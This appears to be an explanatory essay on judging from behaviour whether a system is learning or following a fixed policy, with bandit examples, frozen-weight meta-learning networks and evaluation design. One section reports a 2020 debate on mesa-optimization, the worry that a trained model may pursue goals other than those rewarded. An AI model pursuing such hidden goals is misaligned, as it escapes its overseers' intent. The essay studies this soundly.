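# Telling from behaviour whether a system is learning or following a fixed policy

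## Learners, fixed policies and performance curves

Psychologists, economists and machine-learning researchers often have to judge from behaviour alone whether a system is learning. The system may be a rat in a maze, a bidder in a repeated auction or a language model working through a series of programming tasks. The observer has a list of scores in time order, usually with a plot of them called a performance curve, and wants to know whether the system is a learner or is following a fixed policy. A learner's later choices depend on earlier feedback in a way that tends to raise its performance. A fixed policy is a rule of behaviour that does not change during the observation.

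Suppose that two software assistants answer questions about a company's database, twenty questions a round for ten rounds. After every round each assistant gets back a marked copy of its answers. The note-keeping assistant writes down what it got wrong and reads its notes before the next round. The forgetful assistant throws the marked copy away and starts every round exactly as it started the opening one. Their scores might look like this:

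| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-keeping assistant | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| Forgetful assistant | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

Both end up with 118 right answers out of 200, and both scores rise by about four. The note-keeper's questions stayed equally hard throughout, and its scores rose because of its notes. The forgetful assistant's scores rose because its questions got easier over the rounds. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which is which. Flat scores would be just as ambiguous. The note-keeper's scores would have stayed level if its questions had become harder as fast as its notes improved, and so would the forgetful assistant's on questions of constant difficulty. To tell the two apart, an observer would also need to know how the difficulty of the questions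 changed.

### The basic vocabulary

A policy is a rule that determines what a system does, or with what probability, given what it has observed. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a reward and adjusts to get more reward later. A fixed policy can involve chance, so variation in behaviour is not, on its own, a sign of learning. For example, "guess heads 70% of the time" is a fixed policy even though the guesses differ from toss to toss. With language models, the software usually draws each next word from a probability distribution, so the same question can get two different answers.

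Policies also differ in how much of the past they use. In *Continual Learning Bench*, a set of tests for whether language-model systems improve with experience, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) call a system stateless if it conditions only on the current problem, and stateful if it also conditions on the whole history of earlier problems and rewards. The forgetful assistant is stateless, meaning that it follows a memoryless policy. The note-keeper is stateful, but its rule, "read the notes, then answer", never changes. So "fixed" only means something relative to a stated amount of memory, and making this precise requires a formal definition.

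A reward is a number that scores an outcome. Feedback is anything the system gets back about how it did, including rewards. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent (a model that acts over many steps, for instance by running commands) sequences of related tasks. After each attempt, the agent received feedback that included a reward between 0 and 1 and text, such as how many tests its code had passed. Each attempt was an episode, the reinforcement-learning term for one run from a fresh start until the agent submits a solution, reaches the goal or hits a limit. The researchers grouped attempts into rounds of sixteen. The agent's weights and retained experience stayed the same within a round, so the round's average estimated how good the system was at that moment. A point on a performance curve is often such an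 average.

The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training changes them. A training iteration is one round of experience followed by a possible update of whatever the system stores, whether weights, notes or something else. The word "possible" matters. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a comparison of methods for updating language models in stages, writes the step roughly as

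$$\theta_k = U_k(\theta_{k-1}, D_k)$$

$\theta_{k-1}$ is the system before stage $k$, $D_k$ is the training data for that stage and $U_k$ is the update. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), $U_k$ may change the weights, edit the prompt, write to an external memory or do nothing. An observer who has counted ten iterations therefore can't conclude that the system was ever updated. If the developer saved checkpoints (copies of the system after particular iterations), the observer can still test each one separately.

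A model with frozen weights, meaning weights that are no longer updated, can still adapt through in-context learning, by using examples or feedback in its input. For example, a model given three invoices with the correct account codes may code a fourth one correctly. If the three examples are removed, the model loses their help, because its weights never changed. Mirtaheri and colleagues write the model's behaviour as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, a policy that depends on the weights $\theta$ and on the context $c$, the text the model is given. Experience can affect later behaviour through either the weights or the context.

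Learning through context can look a lot like training. *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026) describes a procedure in which an "executor" agent attempts tasks, feedback comes back as a score or a written diagnosis, and an "optimizer" agent rewrites the executor's context for the next iteration. *Learning on the Job* (2026) instead pairs a frozen-weights agent with an external memory that collects verdicts on its work and later corrections. The weights don't change in either system, so we can infer a fixed policy from frozen weights only if the context and memory are frozen too.

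### Two timescales

The same system can have two quite different performance curves, depending on what the horizontal axis shows. One curve shows performance across weight updates. To draw it, the developer gives every checkpoint the same test and plots the scores in order. The other shows performance across attempts while the weights are frozen, for example over a model's first ten games, with the record of earlier games kept in its context.

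For much of the history of reinforcement learning, learners and fixed policies were easy to tell apart. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe a "train-then-fix" practice in which developers train a policy at length and then freeze it for use. One of their examples is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had a performance curve across weight updates during training, but its policy was frozen by the time of the match, so any trend across those games would have needed another explanation.

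Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that Behdin and colleagues discuss as a contrasting case, is harder to judge from its behaviour. Its developer uses users' reactions to suggestions to update the weights, in cycles of an hour and a half to two hours. If a programmer plotted the quality of the suggestions over a working day, the curve would span several weight updates that the programmer couldn't see.

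The two curves can differ. A model may improve from one checkpoint to the next but, at each checkpoint, do no better on its tenth attempt than on its first. A frozen model may also improve within every conversation and fall back to its starting level when a new one begins, which produces a sawtooth if the conversations are plotted end to end. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* therefore tracks behaviour both over turns within a context and over sessions. If a model's weights are frozen, its behaviour can change across sessions only if some store persists between conversations.

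Learning also differs from extra computation in that its effects persist. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Continual Learning in Transition* that search or repeated sampling can improve the answer to a single query but usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards. A plot of score against computing time per question may therefore rise steeply even if the system has learned nothing.

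Some systems are designed to learn on two timescales, one nested within the other. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) studied recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries information from one step to the next, after they had been trained to learn new problems quickly. To see what changed within an episode, the experimenters copied the network at every time step and checked how each copy would act in every possible situation. They separately analysed the slower change across training. A claim that such a system is learning is incomplete unless it specifies the timescale.

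### Change, improvement and learning from feedback

An observer who says a system "is learning" may mean that it changed, that it improved, or that it learned from its feedback, and each claim needs different evidence.

Change is the weakest, meaning only that the policy at the end differs from the policy at the start, for whatever reason. *Learning* (Lövdén, Hansson and Voits, 2026), a review of how different disciplines define the word, notes that injury, hormones, maturation and ageing all alter what an organism can do, and that hardly anyone calls this learning. *Learning in Plants* also excludes fatigue, daily rhythms and temporary fluctuations from learning. Software can change in similar ways, as when a vendor replaces the model or a colleague edits the prompt. A policy can also change without affecting the score. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) treats the two as separate measurements,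 tracking how much the policies of game-playing networks changed during training, including during performance plateaus.

A system has improved if it does better than before on the same tasks or equally hard ones. The forgetful assistant's scores went up, but it did not improve, since it would have done just as well on the easy questions in round one. A real improvement may still come from something other than the system's own learning. *DelegateEval* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents that deal with outside services on a person's behalf, considers a service that relies more on human staff after an update. Customers may well get better service, but the gain from the extra human labour is not evidence that the agent learned anything. Where evaluators cannot separate the human contribution from the effect of the update, the proposal says they should report that attribution is impossible.

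The claim that a system learns from feedback is causal, and it is the strongest of the three. It means that the system does better because of what was in the feedback, so different feedback would have led to different later choices. Scores alone can't establish this, and a system's score can rise even when it is trained on feedback that carries no information about which answers were right.

According to Lövdén and colleagues, a system can learn without its performance improving. They define learning as a system's processing of information from its environment, with a resulting change in the system that alters its behavioural potential and its reactions to that information. The word "potential" addresses what they call the "behavioral silence" problem, in which a system may have stored something but not yet shown it. Their definition also includes learning that makes performance worse. A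 student who memorises a faulty answer key has learned from it, and will do badly in the exam. The term "learner", as defined at the outset, is narrower because it requires a tendency to do better. That suits an observer who has only scores, but it excludes the student with the faulty key, who is plainly not following a fixed policy either.

### Two inferences from a curve

Learning is never directly visible. As *Learning in Plants* puts it, researchers extrapolate it from behaviour. When the behaviour is plotted as a performance curve, two inferences are common.

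One inference is that a system is learning if its performance curve rises. Asawa and colleagues consider a rising reward curve a reliable signal of learning if the problems are equally difficult throughout. They add that difficulty varies in practice, and they warn against drawing conclusions from the height of the curve, because a strong system may score high from the start without learning, while a weaker one that makes good use of its experience still scores lower.

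The other inference is that a flat curve indicates a fixed policy, or at least the absence of learning. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, had groups of language models play a number game ten times in a row. Each player submitted a number, the group tried to make the numbers add up to a hidden target, and the results of all earlier rounds stayed in every model's context. The researchers fitted a line to the number of rounds each group needed in successive games, and took the mostly flat lines as a sign that the models adapted little between games. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found no trend over fifteen rounds of sealed-bid auctions and reported no statistical evidence of learning. This wording is more cautious because it does not claim that the models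 did not learn.

Inferring learning from rising scores is logically independent of inferring a fixed policy from flat scores, so an observer may have good grounds for one inference and none for the other. The first fails if anything other than learning can raise the scores. The second fails if a learner's scores can stay level, or if the test was too weak to detect a rise.

### Why the answer matters

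Much of the practical interest in this distinction comes from testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that developers usually update language models in discrete phases, and that the released model does not learn from its users. If a government institute tests such a model for dangerous capabilities, the result stays valid until the next update because the weights are fixed, although the context is not, as noted above. Test results for a system that gains abilities in use have no such period of validity. Lawfare raises the possibility that test-time training, which updates a model while people are using it, could give the model a new ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack.

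Regulators also distinguish between learning and fixed systems. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result every time for the same input and does not change with use. This is stricter than a fixed policy, which may involve chance. According to the paper, an adaptive algorithm may come to give a different output from the one the agency originally cleared.

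The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, in its wording before the recent Digital Omnibus amendments, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment. A provider can apply that rule from its own records, but an outside tester who sees only the outputs would first have to work out from the system's behaviour whether it is still learning.

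## Deciding what counts as a fixed policy

An observer can describe any learner, not just the note-keeping assistant, as following one rule that never changes. This is true even of a neural network in the middle of training. So the claim that a system follows a fixed policy rules nothing out until the observer says how much of the past the policy may use.

### Rewriting a learner as one fixed rule

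Take a learner that goes through a series of trials. On trial $t$ it observes $x_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. It also carries a memory $m_t$, which might consist of network weights, written notes or a running count. A choice rule $\pi$ gives the probability of each action, and an update rule $U$ revises the memory afterwards:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid m_t, x_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = U(m_t, x_t, a_t, r_t)$$

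The memory changes from trial to trial, and the behaviour changes with it. But the memory on trial 2 depends only on the starting memory and on what happened in trial 1. The memory on trial 3 depends on the memory on trial 2 and on what happened in trial 2, so we can write it out in full:

$$m_3 = U\big(U(m_1, x_1, a_1, r_1),\, x_2, a_2, r_2\big)$$

Carrying on like this, we can write the memory on any trial as a function $F$ of the history $h_t$, the list of everything the learner has observed, done and received before trial $t$. (The starting memory is a constant, so $F$ can absorb it.) Putting $F(h_t)$ in place of $m_t$ in the choice rule gives

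$$\Pi(\cdot \mid h_t, x_t) = \pi(\cdot \mid F(h_t), x_t)$$

$\Pi$ is a single rule that maps whole histories to actions, and it stays the same on every trial. If the updates involve chance, as when training software shuffles its data, the observer can either add the random draws to the history or average over them.

The derivation works for any kind of learner. With gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, the memory is the weights and $U$ is the adjustment after each batch of data. $\Pi$ is then the instruction "redo all the training so far, then do what the resulting network does". The conversion also works in reverse, because a rule from histories to actions can be given a memory that stores the history and an update that appends the latest trial. The rule is a learner if its choices tend to get better with feedback.

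A rule with unlimited memory can fit any record of behaviour, because it can prescribe a different action after every history. An observer who counts such rules as fixed policies therefore can't treat any performance curve, rising or flat, as evidence against a fixed policy.

### A rising curve from a rule that never changes

A two-armed bandit is a choice between two levers with unknown payoff rates. Suppose one lever pays out on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%, and the player picks its first lever by tossing a coin. After that it follows a fixed rule of repeating its choice after a win and switching after a loss.

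On the first trial the player is equally likely to be at either lever, so it earns $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.50$ on average. For later trials, let $p$ be the chance that the player was at the better lever on the trial before. It will be at the better lever now if it was there and won, or if it was at the worse lever and lost:

$$p' = 0.8\,p + 0.8\,(1 - p) = 0.8$$

The $p$ cancels, so the player has an 80% chance of choosing the better lever on every trial after the first. Its expected reward on each of those trials is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Averaged over many players, the reward rises from 0.50 on the first trial to 0.68 on the second and stays there.

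The single step happens because the two payoff rates add up to one. If the levers instead give rewards 80% and 40% of the time, the same calculation gives $p' = 0.6 + 0.2p$, and the average reward goes 0.60, 0.68, 0.696, 0.699, approaching 0.70. This smooth curve with diminishing gains is the shape people usually associate with learning, but the rule that produces it still uses only the previous trial.

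Compare a player that keeps a tally. This one knows that one lever pays 80% and the other 20%, but not which is which. It counts a win on the left or a loss on the right as a vote for the left lever, and the opposite results as votes for the right. It pulls whichever lever is ahead and tosses a coin if they are level. On the original 80% and 20% levers, the average rewards are:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
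|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or switch | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Keep a tally | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The tally player reaches 0.79 by the tenth trial and approaches 0.80, the most that anyone can earn on average. Over 100 trials it collects about 0.8 fewer rewards than a player who pulls the better lever every time. The repeat-or-switch player collects about 12.2 fewer. Most people would probably call the tally player a learner and hesitate over the other one. Yet both follow rules that never change, and what separates them is how much of the past each rule uses. (They would also react differently if somebody swapped the payoffs halfway through.)

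### Stating how much memory the policy may use

One way to make "fixed" precise is to limit how many past trials the rule can use. A policy is fixed with memory $k$ if a single rule, using only the present observation and the last $k$ trials, describes the system's behaviour for the whole run. A memoryless policy is the case $k = 0$. Repeat-or-switch is fixed with memory 1 but not with memory 0. However large $k$ is, the tally rule is not fixed with memory $k$ if the run is long enough, because the result of the first trial can still decide which lever is ahead.

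An observer can test whether a policy is memoryless by checking whether earlier results affect its choice when the present observation is the same. The repeat-or-switch player always repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss, so a few trials are enough to show that it is not memoryless. If no effect appears, the system may be memoryless, or it may depend on the past too weakly to detect in the data.

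A system can fail the test without being a learner, though. A player with the opposite habit, switching after a win and repeating after a loss, depends on feedback just as heavily. Its average reward falls from 0.50 on the first trial to 0.32 on all later ones.

The observer also has to say what counts as the present observation. If the machine displays the last lever pulled and whether it paid, the repeat-or-switch player can read the display and needs no memory of its own. The same ambiguity arises for a language model whose context contains its earlier attempts. The model is memoryless if the present observation is the entire context, but depends on history if it is only the latest question. Both descriptions are correct, so two observers could disagree about whether the model is memoryless while agreeing about everything it does.

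Instead of counting trials, one can count the distinct internal states a policy needs. This makes more sense for a player that remembers forever whether its first pull won, and nothing else. Such a player stores a single yes or no, but it will eventually fail the test for every $k$.

### Networks that adapt with frozen weights

In 2016 two groups of researchers trained neural networks to behave like learners after their weights were fixed. Both groups used recurrent networks, which keep a memory in their internal activity, and gave each network its previous action and reward as input.

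Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, started with two-armed bandits. In each episode, they drew each lever's payoff rate at random between 0 and 1 and let the network pull 100 times. They reset the network's internal activity between episodes. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights over 20,000 episodes to raise the total reward. The researchers then froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes.

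The frozen network still found the better lever. The researchers scored it by cumulative regret, the expected reward that a player loses by not always pulling the best lever:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the payoff rate of the best lever and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the rate of the lever pulled on trial $t$. The shortfalls of 12.2 and 0.8 above are regrets over 100 trials. The network had lower regret than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this kind of problem under certain assumptions. These results are averages for the best five of 100 training configurations. The researchers picked the five on one half of the test episodes and scored them on the other half, so selection shouldn't have inflated the scores by much, but a typical configuration may well have done worse.

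In a control experiment, the researchers removed only the reward from the network's inputs, and performance dropped to chance. This is stronger evidence than the regret scores that the network's choices depended on feedback, because a player without reward information cannot tell which of two randomly drawn levers is better.

Another experiment had eleven levers and only five pulls per episode. One lever paid 5 and nine paid 1. The eleventh always paid 1 or less, but the exact amount revealed which lever paid 5. A first pull on one of the ordinary ten would have earned 1.4 on average, and a pull on the informative lever only 0.55. The trained network pulled the informative lever once and then went straight to the lever that paid 5. It gave up reward on the first pull to find the best lever, and its reward then rose from about half a point to 5 on the second. An observer would have good reason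 to call this learning, but the network's behaviour also fits a fixed rule: pull lever eleven, read the number, and pull the lever it indicates.

Wang and colleagues describe the trained agent's policy as fixed, but also describe the agent as able to adapt to each new problem. These descriptions are compatible because the policy is a fixed function that takes the whole history of the episode as its input, so the choice of lever varies with that history.

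The researchers also adapted an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, who in 1949 gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. After a few trials he brought in two new objects. With enough practice, the monkeys guessed on the first trial with each new pair and were right on every trial after that. The version for networks replaced the objects with photographs, and the test used ones that had not appeared in training. With its weights frozen, the network chose the rewarded picture every time from the second trial on. Repeat-or-switch produces exactly the same curve when the payoffs are 100% and 0%, as long as the player repeats the picture and not the side of the screen. We therefore can't tell from the second trial whether the monkey or the network is doing anything more elaborate.

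Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained networks on this task in blocks of six trials and plotted their performance at successive stages of training. Early in training the networks improved slowly within a block, but by the end they needed only one trial to learn, as Harlow's monkeys had. The published curve averages only the 14 of 50 networks that achieved the maximum score. In this report's terms, the slow weight changes replaced one history-dependent rule with a better one, and each rule produced its own curve within the block.

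The 2018 experiments also included a bandit whose payoffs were stable in some periods and volatile in others. People react more strongly to recent results in volatile periods, and so did the frozen network. The researchers' estimates of its effective learning rate (how far a single result shifts the next choice) were thousands of times larger than the 0.00005 rate at which the training algorithm had adjusted the weights. So the training algorithm was not producing the adaptation seen during the test.

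Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used a very similar design, in which the weights encode a learning algorithm and the network's activity stores what that algorithm has learned so far. On bandits with ten levers and 100 pulls, their network collected 83.5 rewards on average, against 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random pulling. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it collected less than the Gittins index, 438.9 against 463.7. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to imitate records of the Gittins index being used, and the imitator matched the Gittins index on new problems. The network could therefore run a better rule that the original training had failed to find.

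Duan and colleagues also sent a network through randomly generated mazes, several times each. In small mazes the average successful route took 52.4 steps on the first visit and 39.1 on the second, which suggests that the network used what it had found out about where the target was. On the third, fourth and fifth visits the averages were 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 steps. In training, the network had never visited the same maze more than twice. As with repeat-or-switch, nearly all the improvement came at once, between the first and second visits, so an observer who watched only visits two to five would have seen no improvement.

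Neuroscientists have since adopted the design because it separates fast adaptation from changes in connection strength. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, the model's weights stay fixed for sessions of 500 trials, so any learning from trial to trial has to happen in the network's activity. The model in *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* adapts when the rewarded choice switches, even though its weights are frozen.

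### The argument over what these networks show

In 2020 several AI-safety researchers argued online about what to conclude from such results. The argument drew on the idea of mesa-optimization, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) for when a trained model is itself an optimizer. The worry is that such a model could pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

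Adam Scholl started the discussion with a post on the 2018 paper and an interview with Matthew Botvinick, one of its authors. According to Scholl, a second learning algorithm emerged without the researchers intending it, and this would happen whenever a system has memory, gets its weights from reinforcement learning and trains on a series of related tasks. Scholl pointed to the improvement after the weights were fixed, and took the results as tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce mesa-optimizers.

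Rohin Shah replied that nobody who knew the basic theory should have been surprised. In a bandit, the best policy has to keep track of past rewards, since nothing else distinguishes the levers, and reinforcement learning tends to find near-optimal policies. So a trained network will explore and then settle on the better lever, which Shah compared to a game-playing network using the ball's position to choose its moves. Shah was willing to call the process learning and to locate it in the network's activity, but did not think the results were a reason to change one's mind about mesa-optimization. If the term refers to a search algorithm encoded in the weights, the experiments provided almost no evidence for it, because they showed what a good policy does and not how the network computes it. If it only means that a policy adapts without weight updates, any intelligent system trained this way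 would qualify.

Scholl answered that several of the original researchers had published in machine learning and still presented the effect as new. Scholl also pointed to an experiment meant to reveal the kind of algorithm involved. In this "two-step task", each of two opening moves usually leads to its own room and occasionally to the other, and one room gives a reward far more often than the other. Sometimes a player makes a move, lands in the room it seldom leads to, and gets a reward. A player that merely repeats rewarded moves will then make the same move again, while one that takes account of how moves lead to rooms will switch, because the other move is more likely to lead back to that room. The frozen network switched, which excludes the simplest rules. But this is still evidence from behaviour, and Wang and colleagues had cautioned in 2016 that the pattern could be interpreted in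 other ways. Evan Hubinger, whose paper had introduced the term, agreed with Shah that the results were not evidence about the network's internal structure.

For someone trying to interpret a performance curve, Shah's main point seems right. When training rewards the total over 100 pulls, success means improving within the episode, and that improvement can't reveal which of many possible rules produces it. But the theory describes the best policy and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The shortfall with 50 levers, and the 36 networks out of 50 that missed the maximum score on Harlow's task, show that experiments were needed to find out whether it would. Scholl's post also gave readers a vivid example of adaptation with frozen weights, which at least one commenter found startling.

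### Locating a known task or learning a new one

In a follow-up, Abram Demski asked when a policy that depends on history should be called a learner. He imagined a system that predicts the weather. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a good predictor will forecast more rain after the first wet day. If longer wet spells make further rain more likely, its forecasts will improve as a wet spell goes on, even though its weights don't change. If the patterns themselves drift, the predictor has to handle so many cases that it starts to look like a general learning algorithm. Demski couldn't find a sharp boundary between these cases but leaned towards thinking that the two extremes differ in kind. Shah thought they differed only in degree, like warm and hot water.

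Demski called the less ambitious end "task location". A system locates a task if it already has a suitable policy for it and uses feedback only to work out which task it is facing. The tally player does exactly this. It comes prepared for two possibilities, "left pays 80%" and "right pays 80%", and the votes tell it which one holds. If the better lever alternated on every trial, a child might catch on after a while, but the tally player would never do better than chance, however long it played. A system that did catch on, without any preparation for alternating levers, would have learned a new task. (Demski asked the same about language models, where examples in the prompt may teach a skill or merely indicate which skill is wanted.)

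The frozen networks fall somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of levers whose payoff rates always added up to one, so a result on either lever gave information about both. These networks did worse on levers with unrelated rates than networks trained on such levers, as one would expect if they had been working out which task from a familiar family they faced. But networks trained only on rates of 25% and 75% also did well when the rates could be any pair that added up to one, so they could do more than choose between two memorised cases.

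An observer can test the distinction if they can set tasks outside the family the system trained on. This requires knowing what the training included, which is realistic for a small network trained on a bandit task but much less so for a large language model.

### Learners as Bayes-optimal policies

Probability theory gives a precise account of task location, which covers much of what people mean by learning. A Bayesian player starts with a prior, a probability for each task it might be facing, and revises these probabilities as results come in. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it earns the highest expected reward given the prior.

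For the player who knows that the levers pay 80% and 20%, the tally rule is Bayes-optimal. A vote for the left lever is four times as likely if the left lever is the better one, so each vote multiplies the odds by four. If the left lever is ahead by $d$ votes, then

$$\frac{P(\text{left is better})}{P(\text{right is better})} = 4^d$$

A lead of three votes means odds of 64 to 1. Every pull yields one vote whichever lever it is on, so the player gains nothing by exploring and should pull the lever with the most votes. In most problems, exploring means giving up some immediate reward, and the optimal policy is much harder to compute. But it is still a fixed function of the history, and a player could in principle work it out before the first trial.

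Michael Duff described such calculations in 2002 as compiling a learning strategy in advance and then loading it into an agent. In 2019 Pedro Ortega and colleagues applied the idea to recurrent networks, arguing that training across many tasks makes a network's activity track only the features of the history that a Bayes-optimal player would need. In the bandit above, the only such feature is the lead. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) bases the conclusion in its title on experiments with prediction and bandit tasks of 20 steps each. The February 2026 review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* explains why such networks explore without anyone programming them to. The training objective is the total reward over several episodes of the same problem, so finding out early what kind of problem it is increases later reward.

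With this approach, once the prior is specified, the observer can calculate what the best fixed policy would do after each history and compare the system's choices with that benchmark, much as both 2016 papers did with the Gittins index. A mismatch could mean that the system is not adapting at all, is adapting badly, or is adapting well from a different prior.

### The lookup-table objection

Shah's remark that behaviour doesn't reveal how a network computes its choices is a version of an older objection. For any learner, we can imagine a table listing what it would do after every possible history. A machine that only looks up its history in this table would behave exactly like the learner, with the same learning curve and the same responses to feedback. The philosopher Ned Block made this argument famous in 1981 as an objection to judging intelligence by conversation alone. Applied to learning,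 it implies that no behavioural test can distinguish a system that works things out from one that has all the answers stored.

The objection is logically sound, but the tables quickly become too large to build. A trial with two levers and two possible results can go four ways, so a table for ten trials has 349,525 entries, and one for 100 trials has about $5 \times 10^{59}$. The network in the first bandit experiment had 48 hidden units and handled 100 trials, so it can't have stored such a table and must have used a more compact method. The tally rule, for example, only has to distinguish 199 possible values of the lead over the same 100 trials. But ruling out the full table doesn't identify which method the network used.

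Whether the table counts as a learner depends on the definition. It is a learner in the sense used here, because its later choices depend on earlier feedback and tend to improve. An observer can establish this from behaviour. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd presumably thinks that learning requires a particular kind of internal process. By that definition, the observer has to look inside the system, because a better behavioural experiment won't help.

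### Moore's limits on identifying a machine

There is a limit to what an observer can establish from a finite record, even without asking about the internal process. The mathematician Edward Moore worked out this limit in 1956 for machines with a finite number of internal states. In a Moore machine, the current state determines the output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. Repeat-or-switch is a Moore machine with two states, "pull left" and "pull right", that changes state only after a loss.

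Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine from all possible machines. For any machine observed over 1,000 trials, there is another that behaves identically while counting the trials, then does something different. A system that has followed a memoryless policy so far might therefore start learning on trial 1,001, and one that has been adapting might stop.

Moore showed that a finite experiment can identify a machine if the observer knows the maximum number of states it could have, provided that the machine can get from any state to any other and that no two of its states are indistinguishable from outside. Suppose an experimenter controls when the levers pay and knows that the player has at most two states. The player pulls left, left, right, right, left, and the experimenter makes the first four pulls a win, a loss, a win and a loss. The five pulls show what the player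 does after a win and after a loss at each lever, so they identify repeat-or-switch completely. A player with more states could produce the same five pulls and then stay on the left for ever.

Moore also considered an observer who knows the machine's full design but not its current state. If the machine has $n$ distinguishable states, the observer can determine its final state with some experiment of at most $n(n-1)/2$ inputs, which is 45 for ten states. Anatoly Karatsuba soon lowered the bound to $(n-1)(n-2)/2 + 1$, or 37 inputs for ten states, and proved that it can't go lower.

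These theorems are about deterministic machines. If a policy randomises, an observer can only grow more confident about its responses as trials accumulate. Both cases require an assumption about memory. An observer can settle in five pulls whether a system with at most two states is fixed, but no amount of observation can settle it if the number of states has no limit.

### Agents that never stop learning

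The definitions so far concern behaviour during an observation. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) instead defines what it means for an agent never to stop learning. In the standard view, an agent searches for a policy that brings high long-term reward and stops searching once it finds one. The paper defines a continual learning agent as one that we can understand as carrying out an implicit search indefinitely. Continual reinforcement learning is any setting in which all the best agents are continual learning agents.

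By this standard the tally player is a learner that eventually stops. Its lead tends to grow without limit, so sooner or later it pulls the same lever on every trial, just as a memoryless player would. Repeat-or-switch is harder to classify. It never settles on one lever, because it switches after every loss, which happens on about a third of trials. If it is searching among the policies "always pull left" and "always pull right", the search never ends, but if repeat-or-switch is itself one of the candidate policies, the search was over before the first pull. So this definition also requires the observer to specify the set of policies being searched.

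No finite record can show that an agent meets the definition, because "indefinitely" refers to an endless future, and Moore's counting machine shows why. An observer can instead check whether the agent still responds to feedback late in a run, but the answer depends on when the check takes place. If someone starts watching a tally player on trial 50, it will almost certainly pull the better lever every time, win or lose. From those trials alone, nobody could tell it from a player that had never used feedback.

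## Setting up the comparison: fixed tests, fixed opponents and a copy without memory

The forgetful assistant seemed to improve only because its questions got easier. Much of test design is meant to prevent this by keeping conditions the same, so that little besides the system itself can change the score. When conditions have to vary, an observer can compare the system with a second copy that has had no chance to learn.

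### Giving every checkpoint the same test

A developer who has saved ten checkpoints of a model in training can best plot its performance over time with a held-out test. This is a set of tasks used only for measurement, whose results never reach the system as feedback. All ten checkpoints get the same tasks, prompt, time limit and scoring program. Running them all at the end, in random order, helps because anything that changes over weeks of training, such as an outside website the tasks rely on, then affects early and late checkpoints alike.

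Scores collected during training lack this protection. For example, the scoring program might reject correct answers that end in a full stop until somebody fixes it between the fifth and sixth checkpoints. If 8% of the answers are of this kind, the score jumps by eight points and the training seems to have worked. Retesting the first checkpoint alongside every later one would expose the mistake. The first checkpoint can't have learned anything in the meantime, so if its score jumps too, the cause is in the test.

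Clearing a checkpoint's context erases what it saw in a test, but a system with lasting memory may retain some of it and so learn from the test itself. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) includes an experiment with Mem0, software that extracts short facts from an agent's conversations and retrieves the relevant ones later. The agent answered the same 50 questions after different amounts of training. Mem0 kept saving facts during the tests, so even before training the agent's scores differed slightly from those of a copy without memory.

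The tester can avoid this by copying the memory, testing the copy and throwing it away. In one experiment in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) froze each agent's memory at a set point in a sequence of tasks and tested it only on later tasks, so nothing in the memory could have come from the test.

### Task order

If the horizontal axis shows attempts instead of checkpoints, the observer can't ask the same question ten times, because a system that remembered the marked answer would get it right from then on. The tasks have to differ, so their difficulty may change along the sequence.

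Suppose a memoryless system solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and the sequence has ten of each. Its success rate climbs from 30% to 90% if the hard tasks come first and falls from 90% to 30% if the easy ones do. If the observer reshuffles the tasks for every run and averages over many runs, the expected rate is 60% at every position, so the trend disappears. A single shuffle isn't enough, since it could put most of the easy tasks near the end.

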